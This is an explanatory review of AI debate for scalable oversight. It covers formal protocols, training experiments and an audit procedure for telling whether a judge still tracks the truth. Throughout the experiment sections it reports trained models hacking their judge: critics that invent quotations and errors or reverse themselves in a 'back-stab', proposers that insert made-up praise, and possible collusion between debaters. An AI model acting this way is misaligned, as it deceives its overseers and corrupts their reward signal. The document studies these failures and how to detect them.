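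| Protocol | What the critic does | Main requirements | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Points to a wrong step | The proposer can write out every step | The honest side is more likely to win on each question, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power |
| Prover-estimator debate | Estimates how likely each part is to be true | Small errors about the parts barely affect the conclusion, and the proposer can answer every part | At equilibrium, the proposer answers nearly all questions correctly |
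| Li and colleagues' protocol | Objects to fragility, or picks a part at random | The argument's sensitivity stays below a set limit, and the proposer can answer every part | Honesty is the best strategy for both sides on each question |

All three rely on human judgement to settle the final, small question, so they don't protect against a systematic error in that judgement.

### Which pattern each rule blocks

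None of these papers was written to prevent mirrored accusations, goalpost shifts or reductio escalation. The connections below are inferences from how the rules work, and nobody has tested them experimentally.

Rules that record commitments should make debaters less likely to change their demands after an answer. In the debate about the late bid, the critic first said that the log was in UTC. When line 3 refuted this, the critic demanded proof that the clock was accurate. If the rules had held the critic to one objection, line 3 would have ended the debate in the proposer's favour. Cross-examination could also set the standard of proof in advance. Before citing line 3, the proposer could have asked a copy of the critic whether a statement in the log would settle the time zone.

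The drawback is that if the clock was wrong but the critic had chosen the UTC objection, the critic would lose a debate it should have won. Running the debate several times, with a different objection each time, would reduce that risk.

Narrowing the debate to one claim should help with mirrored accusations. "You invented line 3" becomes the claim that line 3 doesn't exist, which the judge can check in the log. Sometimes software can do the checking. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes early experiments in which the judge saw only short, verified quotations from a text. Debaters then have no reason to accuse each other of inventing quotations. The rules should exclude accusations of bad faith, since the judge can't check them.

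The rules also need to specify who chooses the claim. A dishonest debater who gets to choose could pick a small mistake by its opponent that doesn't affect the answer. Barnes and Christiano's rules guard against a similar problem by adding another question to each round: given everything both sides have said, which answer is better? If the debate moves to that question, the honest debater can explain why the mistake doesn't matter.

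A limit on fragility should make reductio escalation harder. Suppose a debater describes six steps from a policy to a nuclear war, and the conclusion fails if any step fails. Each step must then have a weight of 1, so the argument's sensitivity is 6, which exceeds a limit of 4.

The debater could get around this by presenting two claims and dividing each into three steps in the next round. The sensitivities would be 2 and 3, both within the limit, so the designer also has to limit the number of rounds. In Li and colleagues' protocol, only the proposer makes arguments of this kind, so in an ordinary debate the limit would have to apply to the critic too. The limit also wouldn't stop a debater who claims only that a war is possible.

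### Letting the debaters agree

Another approach is to have the models work together to resolve their disagreement instead of competing. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted a method from human mediation. It used difficult questions on which two models disagreed and one was right. In each turn, the models looked for the crux, the specific premise or step they disagreed about. Each model then kept its answer or adopted the other's. The discussion ended when they agreed, or after five turns.

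The researchers compared this with a debate in which neither model could change its answer, using two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Collaboration did better in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets, and the difference was statistically clear in eight. The table shows the averages.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Both models argue separately, without replying to each other | 57.0% |
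| Collaboration | 62.1% |
| Always accept the stronger model's answer | 64.6% |

Collaboration clearly beat debate here, but on average it didn't beat trusting the stronger model. That comparison matters even though a developer may not know which model is stronger. The improvement ranged from 4.3 percentage points with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 to 21.3 with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. In a further test with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, debate did slightly better than collaboration when the judges were stronger.

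The judge, GPT-4o-mini, contributed very little. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the models agree on the right answer. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an agreement trap.

They assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they accept that dishonest models would undermine either method. This is a serious limitation because oversight has to work even when a model might be dishonest. Collaboration removes one reason to make false accusations, but it also removes the opponent whose job is to object. It seems most useful for models that developers already have some reason to trust, or for finding the central disagreement before an adversarial debate begins.

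### What developers have tried in training

The papers on the three formal protocols contain proofs but no training experiments. Jiang and colleagues instructed their models to collaborate but didn't train them to do so.

The rules that Kenton and colleagues used in training were much simpler. The proposer gave a solution, the critic responded and the proposer could reply. The models could reason privately first, but the text that the opponent and judge saw was limited to 150 words. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend giving the two debaters separate roles, as this format does, and asking for explicit probabilities. Developers could get these by sampling a model several times or by reading the probabilities it assigns to its possible answers.

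Cross-examination is probably the easiest of the untested rules to add, since it only requires running a debater again with part of the conversation removed. A developer could train one pair of models with the rule and another without it, then count how often each pair changes its claims after a refutation. Limits on fragility will be harder to use, because the debaters must first agree on how the parts of an argument combine. Some arguments have a clear rule for this, such as a majority vote among papers, but most arguments in ordinary language don't.

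## Training the debaters and reading what they learn

If a judge believes false accusations, a critic trained to win should start making them. Two training experiments from 2026, one by Wells and colleagues and one by Kenton and colleagues, test this prediction. An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters on questions about a short story that the judge could see only in quotations. It assigned each debater an answer, so the debaters learned to defend answers but not to choose them.

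In the two newer experiments, the proposer chose its own answer to mathematics problems with known answers. The researchers did not use the known answers to reward the debaters, only to check what they had learned.

### A critic that attacked every answer

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, to debate competition mathematics in front of a much smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B. In the short version, the critic answered the proposal once. In the longer version, the proposer then replied and the critic spoke again. For comparison, the researchers trained one model on the true answers and another as a consultant with no opponent.

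Accuracy on unseen problems rose in all of these runs. Both debate runs did better than the consultant and worse than the model trained on true answers, as the researchers had hoped. But the critic learned to condemn every proposal, right or wrong, in harsh, emotive language, repeatedly calling solutions incomplete or inadequate. In the longer version, the judge became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers.

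The critic also learned a trick that works only in the longer version, which the researchers call a back-stab. It agreed in its first turn that the proposal looked correct, then declared it wrong in its last turn. Agreeing first probably helps because the proposer has no objection to answer in its reply and can't respond to the final attack.

They repeated the experiment with a stronger judge, the same Qwen model that the debaters started from. It drifted in the same direction, but more slowly and less far. This judge could grade the solutions almost perfectly before training, and the different methods gave similar results. That fits the finding by Elasky and colleagues that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers.

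A proposer can improve under constant attack as long as the judge still accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. But some of the improvement here may just be Qwen learning to fit what it already knew into less space. Kenton and colleagues point out that it could already solve most of these problems, and that the researchers had held it back by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). The consultant's accuracy also rose, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

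Wells and colleagues caution that they used only one random seed per method and put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the consultant. They also had no run with an untrained critic, so they can't say whether training the critic contributed anything.

### A critic that kept the judge accurate

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, so that the model had something left to learn. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the unseen problems by itself. The debaters, trained from a larger Gemini 2.5 Flash model, started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it.

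Without a critic, the proposer learned to add imagined comments to its solutions, in which the judge or an opponent approved of the solution. About 90% of solutions had such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One of the problems concerns a secretary who always types the top letter from a pile. A boss adds nine letters to the pile in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? The proposer assumed that letter 9 would arrive before the secretary typed anything else, and answered 128. The right answer is 704, because letter 9 might arrive later or the secretary might already have typed it. The judge accepted the proposer's solution, which was full of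 made-up praise for its clear logic.

With a critic, the imagined comments disappeared, but the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex numbers. Quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes, but the critic's reward was its share of the votes, so winning one vote still earned it 0.125.

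Two of the published debates show what the critic could do in about 100 words. In the first, the proposer gave about 15.86 as the smallest value of an expression. The critic correctly objected that the calculation relied on a value that no positive numbers could produce. The true minimum is about 15.97. In the second, the proposer was correct, but the critic accused it of contradicting itself over a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

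The researchers summarise the benefit as recovering 45% of the gap between training against the judge alone and training on the true answers. Using the peak accuracies of 72.6%, 74.7% and 77.3%, this is

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The percentage sounds larger than the two-point improvement behind it. It is also imprecise, because the upper figure comes from a single run. If that run had peaked one point higher, debate would have recovered only about 37% of the gap. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

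The steadier accuracy later in training is more useful, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when a model has peaked. A method whose accuracy declines after the peak is risky even if its best version is good.

Debate training was also less efficient. To keep it stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the usual rate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. Since both debaters were the same model, learning one role may have interfered with learning the other.

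### What the word limit did

These results depended on keeping critiques short. The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew with every word over the limit. All three worked about equally well. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and sometimes dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy held steady.

Some real mistakes take more than 150 words to explain, though, and a critic that has to leave them out can't help the judge find them. Kenton and colleagues see this as one of the method's main drawbacks, but they think current models will learn to hack the judge by default without some restriction on the players.

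They suspect that the critic's advantage comes from speaking second. The proposer has to write a solution that will survive any objection, while the critic can read it and choose the objection most likely to work.

### Invented quotations and angry rebuttals

The standard judge could check much of the mathematics itself, unlike people overseeing a far more capable system. To get closer to that situation, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words.

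Faced with this judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It routinely invented quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, often in bold or capital letters. Its valid objections were nearly all about copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed, even though its instructions were to ignore persuasive language and treat the critique with suspicion.

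The researchers then let the proposer reply to the critic. The proposer used bold text, capitals and accusations of its own, but the verdicts still improved. They were most accurate with a critique and a rebuttal, less accurate with a critique alone, and least accurate with no critic. The proposer's own accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a proposer almost as accurate as training with the standard judge and no rebuttal.

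This exchange of accusations is the closest thing to a mirrored accusation in these experiments, but it did not make the debate useless. One side's accusations had more substance than the other's. When a proposer accuses the critic of inventing a quotation, the judge can check the quotation against the original solution. The judge also paid more attention to the mathematics when the debate included a rebuttal.

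In one published example, the critic urged the judge to examine a derivative closely without saying what was wrong with it. The proposer called the critique baseless but also restated the derivative and explained why it supported the answer. The judge correctly accepted the answer. A coder should record both the accusation and the explanation, since the explanation alone may have persuaded the judge. Researchers could test this by showing the judge a set of rebuttals with and without the accusations.

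How much a rebuttal helps probably depends on how much there is to correct. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, rebuttals made no difference because the verdicts were already sound. Elasky and colleagues found that their untrained debaters gained nothing from rebuttals, but warned that rebuttals might still help in training.

### Why telling the critic to be honest did not work

Kenton and colleagues tried two sets of instructions for the critic. The first told it to confirm correct solutions and warned that misleading the judge would be a failure. The second told it to present the strongest evidence it could against the proposer. After training, critics under either set attacked and quibbled in the same way, because both earned their reward by getting solutions rejected.

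The researchers also tried instructing debaters to mislead. A proposer told to give wrong answers did so at first, and sometimes revealed the plan by mentioning its instructions. It later learned to ignore them and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake.

A critic told to mislead the weakened judge invented arithmetic errors. Training did not correct this, because inventing errors won debates and so earned reward. The judge's verdicts were worse with this critic, but the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as before.

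Wells and colleagues argue that the instructions and the original model determine how the debaters behave at the start of training, but that the order of turns and the rule for awarding rewards matter more for the behavior they settle into. If this is right, a designer can use instructions to get better debates early in training, but needs to change the reward to keep them.

The obvious change is to reward the critic when the judge reaches the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this using the true answers, with the proposer frozen, and the critic improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded the critic for labelling solutions correctly itself, it learned to do so reasonably well. So the critic could learn to identify correct solutions but struggled to convince the judge, whose verdicts may have been too inconsistent, or changed too rarely, for the critic to learn which arguments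 worked. Rewarding correct verdicts also requires an answer key, which a developer could use to train the proposer directly.

### Selecting arguments instead of training debaters

Arcadia Alignment studied the same question without training any models. In most of its debates, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both debaters, and the judges were weaker open-weight models. The group generated solutions, critiques, and 20 rebuttals to each critique.

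The group's way of simulating training by selection is called best-of-n. To simulate light training, the researchers imagine drawing a few solutions at random and keeping the one the judge likes most. Drawing more solutions simulates heavier training. If N solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), and n of them are drawn with replacement, the chance of keeping the solution ranked r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

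With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. For critiques the ranking is reversed, so those that hurt the proposer most are the most likely to be selected.

Without a critic, heavier selection on coding problems produced solutions that won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic fixed this both for coding problems and for formal proofs in the language Lean. On visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy by 20 percentage points even without a critic.

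A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the coding problems and puzzles, but on the Lean proofs it lowered accuracy and the proposer won more often. Giving the proposer the last word evidently helped some wrong proofs get accepted.

Debate also uses more text than a single answer, so the group compared it with a proposer that could think for correspondingly longer. Debate was still better on the coding problems and puzzles, but not on the proofs.

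Neither selecting the most damaging critiques nor selecting the best rebuttals made a clear difference on average. But selecting critiques did help on five of the ten coding problems, where the most damaging critiques were more likely to contain a specific input that made the program fail. On another problem, even the best critics couldn't find such an input, and selection made the results worse.

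A critique can win with a counterexample that is partly wrong. One program was supposed to calculate how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point on a branching path. In the critic's test case, the walk starts in the middle of a line of three points. The program gave 6 steps. The critic said the answer was 4, and the judge became certain that the program was wrong. Both answers were wrong, because the walk takes one step to reach an end and then four more on average to reach the other, for a total of 5.

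In a follow-up, one of the researchers compared two ways of using the same number of critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy a lot. Searching for the single most damaging critique added little, except on coding problems with a rebuttal. This suggests a developer may gain more from several independent critics than from one very aggressive one.

Best-of-n treats each problem separately, so a critic can't learn a trick on one problem and use it on the next. Kenton and colleagues found signs that such tricks transfer well. The gap between rewards on training problems and unseen problems was small when they trained against a judge, but much larger when they trained on the true answers. Their explanation is that a judge tends to make the same mistakes on every question, while solving each problem takes more specific skills. When they used only a fifth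 of the training problems, the proposer without a critic began to exploit the judge sooner.

The debaters in the Arcadia Alignment experiments also could not reason privately before arguing. Critics sometimes claimed several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, and by then the judge may have stopped trusting the critic. A trained critic that could think first would make a better case.

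Best-of-n is also not necessarily cheap. Generating the arguments for one problem cost about $500, while Wells and colleagues estimate that a full training run with their smaller model cost about $250. But outside researchers can use best-of-n with models they can't train, and can vary the pressure on each debater separately.

### Why the experiments disagree

The table compares the main conditions. The columns for the weakened judge and for best-of-n include debates with and without a rebuttal.

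| | Qwen debaters | Gemini debaters, standard judge | Gemini debaters, weakened judge | Claude debaters, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | Mathematics the model could mostly solve already | Harder mathematics | Harder mathematics | Code, puzzles and proofs the model often got wrong |
| Judge | Small model, or one equal to the debaters | Smaller model that reasoned at length | The same smaller model, answering briefly | Weaker models, mostly giving one-word verdicts |
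| Longest critique | 768 tokens, or roughly 500 words | 50–150 words | 50–150 words | One to three paragraphs |
| Last speaker | Critic | Critic | Critic, or proposer after a rebuttal | Critic, or proposer after a rebuttal |
| Effect on verdicts | Many more correct answers rejected | Accuracy held up | Accuracy fell, but less with a rebuttal | Not the main measure |
| Effect on proposer | Accuracy rose | Accuracy rose and stayed near its peak | Accuracy was highest with a rebuttal | A critic usually raised accuracy |

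The difficulty of the problems probably matters because it determines how often an honest critic can win. A critic that objects only to real mistakes can win at most 5% of its debates against a proposer that is right 95% of the time, and at most 30% against one that is right 70% of the time. The Qwen critic had few mistakes to find, so it had more to gain from inventing them. This incentive should grow in any successful training run, because a better proposer makes fewer mistakes. Adding harder problems as training goes on might reduce it.

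The judge's ability matters too. Gemini's standard judge could solve two-thirds of the problems and usually checked the critic's objections step by step, while Llama and the weakened Gemini judge both accepted confident assertions. The most encouraging result is therefore less relevant to overseeing a system far better than its judge, which is the situation debate is supposed to help with.

Length limits explain only part of the difference. When Gemini's critic had no limit, it won almost every debate and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Qwen's critic could write several times as much as the length-limited Gemini critic and also misled the judge, but the proposer's accuracy still rose.

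Who speaks last may also affect the verdicts. In the longer Qwen debates, the extra round gave the critic a second turn, and verdicts got much worse. With Gemini's weakened judge, the extra turn went to the proposer, and verdicts improved. The results on Lean proofs count against a general rule that the proposer should have the last word. Nobody has yet trained two otherwise identical pairs of debaters and changed only the last speaker, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

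Results also differ on whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and concluded that the two debaters need to train together. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary, unselected critic was good enough. These findings could both be right, because a proposer in training has thousands of chances to learn what a frozen critic misses, whereas best-of-n can choose only among solutions the proposer has already written.

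### Which of the three patterns appeared

None of the researchers counted mirrored accusations, goalpost shifts or reductio escalation, so we have only their descriptions and some sample transcripts. The clearest example of these patterns is the exchange of accusations between Gemini's critic and proposer. The exchange was not fully symmetrical, because the critic invented facts about the solution while the proposer had a real solution to defend.

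The Qwen critic's reversal resembles a goalpost shift, since the critic abandoned its first assessment without giving a good reason. The reversal doesn't quite meet the definition, because nobody had refuted that assessment. The critic also demanded complete proofs, which would be a goalpost shift if the proposer had already met a lower standard. But the critic often made this demand in its first critique, so it was asking for too much from the start. A judge can deal with that by judging only whether the final answer is right.

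Neither training experiment's write-up describes anything like reductio escalation. Mathematics problems with a single answer give debaters little opportunity for it, because answering 128 instead of 704 has no alarming consequences. Training on questions about policy or research plans would be a much better test.

The most common bad behaviour was simpler than any of these patterns. Critics asserted, with great confidence and heavy formatting, that a correct answer was wrong. A developer who looks only for elaborate back-and-forth arguments could miss this, especially in a debate where the critic speaks only once.

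### Repairs that might work

Wells and colleagues suggest having both sides write their closing statements at the same time, so that the critic can't tailor its last attack to the proposer's last defence. Anthropic (2023) tried a more extreme version, in which debaters never saw each other's arguments and tried to rebut the most obvious objections in advance. It did this mainly because earlier models often failed to engage with their opponents' arguments.

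Even with simultaneous statements, the critic could agree at first and attack in its closing statement. The proposer would write its own closing statement while the critic still appeared to agree, and would again have no chance to answer. To prevent this, the rules would also have to ban new objections in closing statements or let the proposer answer them. A critic that changes its mind for a good reason should still be able to say so, as long as the proposer can reply.

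They also suggest a large penalty for the critic if the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. This could lead to an endless series of complaints about complaints, unless someone can check the charge. If the charge is that the critic invented a quotation, a program can check it by searching the solution for the quoted words. If the program catches every invented quotation, a modest penalty is enough to remove the incentive to invent them. The developer could also remove false quotations before the judge reads them.

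A critic that can no longer invent quotations may well switch to inaccurate paraphrases or vague complaints about rigour, which are harder to detect. Wells and colleagues say they don't know whether such fixes will together produce a reliable protocol or whether subtler problems will keep replacing the ones the fixes solve.

Kenton and colleagues have ruled out some simpler options, at least in the forms they tried. Allowing draws didn't help, and neither did two methods without a critic. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better led to faster judge hacking, because the judge often preferred one for reasons other than correctness. Making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and judge hacking eventually became worse than usual.

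The best-supported measures so far are strictly limiting the length of critiques and, when the judge is weak, letting the proposer rebut them. The evidence for both comes mainly from one series of experiments on mathematics. Averaging verdicts over several critiques also looks promising, but nobody has yet reported testing it in a full training run.

### Reading the transcripts as training goes on

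Wells and colleagues could not have detected the Qwen critic's behaviour from the proposer's accuracy alone, because accuracy kept rising. They found it after they noticed that the judge was rejecting more correct answers and read the debates. They published transcripts for 20 randomly chosen problems at six points during training, so readers can see how the debaters' arguments change on the same problem.

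A reader can start with the problems that the proposer solved correctly, because on these any critic who says the final answer is wrong is mistaken or lying, although it may still have found a real gap in the reasoning. The reader can then check whether the critic quotes the solution accurately, contradicts its own earlier turn, or changes its tone while its evidence stays the same.

Concessions are also worth tracking. The Gemini critic's concessions became rare as training went on. If a critic starts conceding more often, it may have become more honest, or it may be cooperating with the other debater. Kenton and colleagues warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are trying to win, and that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge. If a critic concedes to wrong answers it would normally catch, that is a reason to stop the run and investigate.

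## Measuring whether the judge still tracks the truth

The training experiments on mathematics needed an answer key to show when a judge was failing. Approval rises both when the proposer improves and when the judge falls for bad answers, so the two cases look the same without a key.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured how far a judge's approval can diverge from the truth. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and trained on those verdicts. It approved 72% of its answers before training and 94% afterwards, but only about 20% were right both times. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning at length. The model's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%, and the reward gap between right and wrong answers fell from 0.31 to 0.06. The experiment had no critic, so it isn't evidence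 against debate, but the same method works for debates if researchers keep a set of known answers hidden from every model and use it only for measurement.

### An audit procedure

1. Before training, set aside questions with known answers from the same source as the training questions. Split them into two halves, and leave the second half alone until the end.
2. Write down which results would stop the run.
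3. At every checkpoint (a saved copy of the debaters), run full debates on the first half. Count the correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and the wrong answers that it accepts and rejects.
4. Have the judge decide the same cases from the proposer's answer alone, to see what the critic adds.
5. Code a random sample of transcripts for the three patterns, without telling the coders which checkpoint each one comes from.
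6. After choosing a final checkpoint, test it on the second half. The best of 20 checkpoints will have been partly lucky on the first half.

The stopping rule depends on what the debate is for. Someone who acts on the judge's verdicts could stop when the judge becomes less accurate than it would be if it accepted every answer. Someone who only wants a better proposer could stop when the reward gap falls below half its starting value or the proposer's accuracy starts to fall. Kenton and colleagues suspect that how quickly a judge gets worse matters more than how good it is. With a rebuttal, their weakened judge declined at about the same rate as the standard one, which may be why its proposer did almost as well as the standard judge's.

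The audit needs testing too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) borrows two checks from laboratory measurement. One compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. The other introduces a change of known size, which the measurement should detect. For a debate audit, a developer could add false accusations to 0%, 25% and 50% of the debates about correct answers and check whether the reward gap changes.

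Kaplan also found that a model's settings can hide the effects of its training. A reasoning model trained on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful answered test questions much like one trained only on correct advice. When Kaplan switched off its reasoning, the effect of the harmful advice appeared. An audit should therefore use the same reasoning settings and word limits as the training run, and repeat some debates with any other settings that people will use.

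### What each measure misses

| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Share of debates that a debater wins | Whether the winner was right |
| Rejection of correct answers | Share of correct answers that the judge rejects | A judge who accepts everything gets a perfect score |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | Share of wrong answers that the judge accepts | A judge who rejects everything gets a perfect score |
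| Accuracy | Share of verdicts that are right | If 95% of answers are correct, accepting everything scores 95% |
| Reward gap | Acceptance rate for correct answers minus acceptance rate for wrong ones | How many verdicts are right |
| MCC | The formula below | Which kind of mistake the judge makes |
| Concession rate | Share of debates in which the critic agrees with the answer | Whether the critic was right to agree |
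| Accusation gap | How much more often the critic attacks wrong answers than correct ones | Whether the attacks identify real faults |

If the judge accepts A correct answers and rejects B, and accepts C wrong answers and rejects D, then

MCC = (AD − BC) / √((A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D))

The four sums are the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers, acceptances and rejections. If the judge rejects everything, the formula gives 0/0, which auditors can treat as 0. Kenton and colleagues add up the counts from neighbouring training steps before applying the formula, so steps with more debates carry more weight.

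Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, show how MCC relates to the reward gap, which statisticians call informedness. If a share q of the answers is correct and the judge accepts a share p of all answers, then

MCC = reward gap × √(q(1 − q) / (p(1 − p)))

MCC can therefore change even when the judge's behavior stays the same. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, whatever the mix. Its MCC is 0.61 when 70% of the answers are correct, but 0.39 when 95% are. In a very successful training run, MCC could fall because the proposer improved, making the judge seem worse. The effect is small when accuracy stays between about 65% and 75%, as it mostly did for Kenton and colleagues' debaters. Chicco and colleagues prefer MCC to the alternatives they tested, but they accept that no single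 score is as informative as the four counts it is calculated from.

### A worked audit

The table shows an invented audit of 1,000 debates at two checkpoints. The proposer gives 700 correct answers at both, which makes the checkpoints easy to compare.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 630 of 700 | 280 of 700 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 90 of 300 | 15 of 300 |
| Accuracy | 84% | 56.5% |
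| MCC | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Reward gap | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Critic's win rate | 28% | 70.5% |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 87.5% | 95% |
| Rejected answers that are wrong | 75% | 40% |

For the early checkpoint, MCC is

(630 × 210 − 70 × 90) / √(700 × 300 × 720 × 280) ≈ 0.61

and for the late one it is

(280 × 285 − 420 × 15) / √(700 × 300 × 295 × 705) ≈ 0.35

The late judge is much worse. It rejects 60% of correct answers, up from 10%, and would be right more often if it accepted every answer, so anyone relying on its verdicts should stop at this point.

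The proposer is still rewarded for being right, because a correct answer wins 40% of the time and a wrong one 5%. If it raised its accuracy from 70% to 80%, it would win 3.5 percentage points more debates, compared with 6 points at the early checkpoint. Training would now need about 2.8 times as many verdicts to distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one equally reliably. But the gap between the two win rates is still more than half its starting value, so a developer who only wants a better proposer could continue training under the rule suggested above.

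The judge accepts far fewer wrong answers than before, and the answers it accepts are more likely to be correct. A developer who had not chosen a stopping rule in advance could cite either improvement as a reason to continue. But rejections have become nearly useless, because a rejection raises the chance that an answer is wrong only from 30% to 40%.

Comparing the judge's approval rate with the proposer's accuracy, as Zhou does, can also mislead. At the early checkpoint, the judge approves 72% of the answers and 70% are correct, but it makes 160 mistakes. The two rates almost match because the judge wrongly approves about as many answers as it wrongly rejects.

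### Whether the critic's attacks mean anything

Suppose the early critic attacks 270 of the 300 wrong answers and 210 of the 700 correct ones, and concedes the rest. Its accusation gap is 90% − 30% = 60 percentage points, and an answer it attacks has a 56% chance of being wrong, compared with 30% for all answers. The late critic attacks 297 of the wrong answers and 665 of the correct ones. The accusation gap falls to 4 points, and an attacked answer has only a 31% chance of being wrong.

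The concession rate falls from 52% to under 4%. A perfect critic would concede 70% of these debates, and would concede more often as the proposer improved. A falling concession rate is therefore a stronger warning when the proposer's accuracy is steady or rising.

The late judge still has a reward gap of 0.35, even though the mere presence of an attack gives it almost no information, so it must be using the content of the attacks or the proposer's answer. The judge's verdicts on answers alone help distinguish these two sources. If the reward gap without the critic is also 0.35, the critic may be adding only extra rejections, whereas a gap of 0.10 would mean the critic is still useful.

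### Cross-play

Cross-play, which pairs each checkpoint's proposer with earlier and later critics, shows changes that don't appear in self-play win rates. The proposer win rates in the table are invented.

| | Proposer at step 100 | Proposer at step 200 | Proposer at step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic at step 100 | 60% | 70% | 78% |
| Critic at step 200 | 50% | 60% | 69% |
| Critic at step 300 | 41% | 51% | 60% |

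Self-play would show only the diagonal, where the proposer's win rate is always 60%, so neither side would appear to have learned anything. The rows show the proposer improving against each critic, and the columns show the critic improving against each proposer. Kenton and colleagues used this method to estimate that their proposer stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, and their critic after about 25%.

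Cross-play can also reveal cycles. As *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains, self-play assumes that a player who beats the latest opponent also beats the earlier ones. That assumption fails in games like rock-paper-scissors. In debate, a critic might move from inventing quotations to quibbling about wording, and the proposer might lose the ability to expose invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycles, but they only matched opponents 5% of the training run apart, so they could have missed a slow cycle.

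An auditor should therefore include opponents from much earlier in training. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) uses a full table of checkpoint pairings to look for cycles and forgetting, but the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of checkpoints. *ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of simulated badminton, plays 200 rallies per pairing, which gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points for results near 50%. With 200 debates per pairing, a full five-by-five table of checkpoints would take 5,000 debates.

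Cross-play win rates still don't show who was right, so the auditor should also calculate the reward gap for each pairing. Suppose the gap is 0.60 when the proposer and critic are both early and 0.35 when both are late. If it is 0.58 when the late proposer meets the early critic, and 0.36 when the early proposer meets the late critic, then the change in the critic explains most of the decline.

A harsher test is to freeze the proposer and judge, train a new critic against them, and see how far the reward gap falls. *VGC-Bench* (2025) tests Pokémon-playing agents in a similar way and notes that the result is only a lower bound on how exploitable an agent is, since a better opponent might exploit it further. Buhl and colleagues also suggest training the critic further against a frozen proposer, but to check whether a model has avoided strategies that would have earned it more reward.

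### How the three patterns would appear

Mirrored accusations should bring the two acceptance rates closer together. If the judge relies on the accusations alone, the reward gap and MCC will be close to zero, whatever the win rate. In the transcripts, the proposer will answer accusations with accusations about as often when it is wrong as when it is right.

The effect of a goalpost shift depends on who makes it. A critic who keeps raising the standard of proof should make the judge reject more correct answers, while a proposer who quietly changes its claim should make the judge accept more wrong ones. To find the turn that misled the judge, an auditor can show partial transcripts to fresh copies of the judge. If the copies accept 80% of correct answers after the proposer's rebuttal but 55% after the critic's next demand, the auditor has reason to examine that demand.

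Reductio escalation should do the most damage on questions whose answers have serious consequences. Suppose the judge rejects 45% of correct answers to those questions and 15% of correct answers to others. If one correct answer in six is to a serious question, the overall rejection rate is only 20%, which might not look alarming. Kaplan had a similar problem in a preliminary test, where a score combining seven kinds of behaviour stayed the same although some of them had changed. Auditors should therefore report results by topic.

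These figures can't identify a pattern by themselves, because a critic that writes "WRONG" in capitals can also get correct answers rejected. To find out whether the coded moves matter, the auditor can remove them from a sample of transcripts and ask the judge to decide again. If the reward gap rises, the moves were doing harm. Replies to a removed move may no longer make sense, so the auditor should remove those too.

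### How many debates to run

The decline in the worked audit is too large to be chance. If the debates are independent, the 95% margin of error for the reward gap is about ±0.06 at the early checkpoint and ±0.04 at the late one. With only 100 debates per checkpoint, the margin of error for the change would be about ±0.23, and a fall of 0.25 would barely exceed it.

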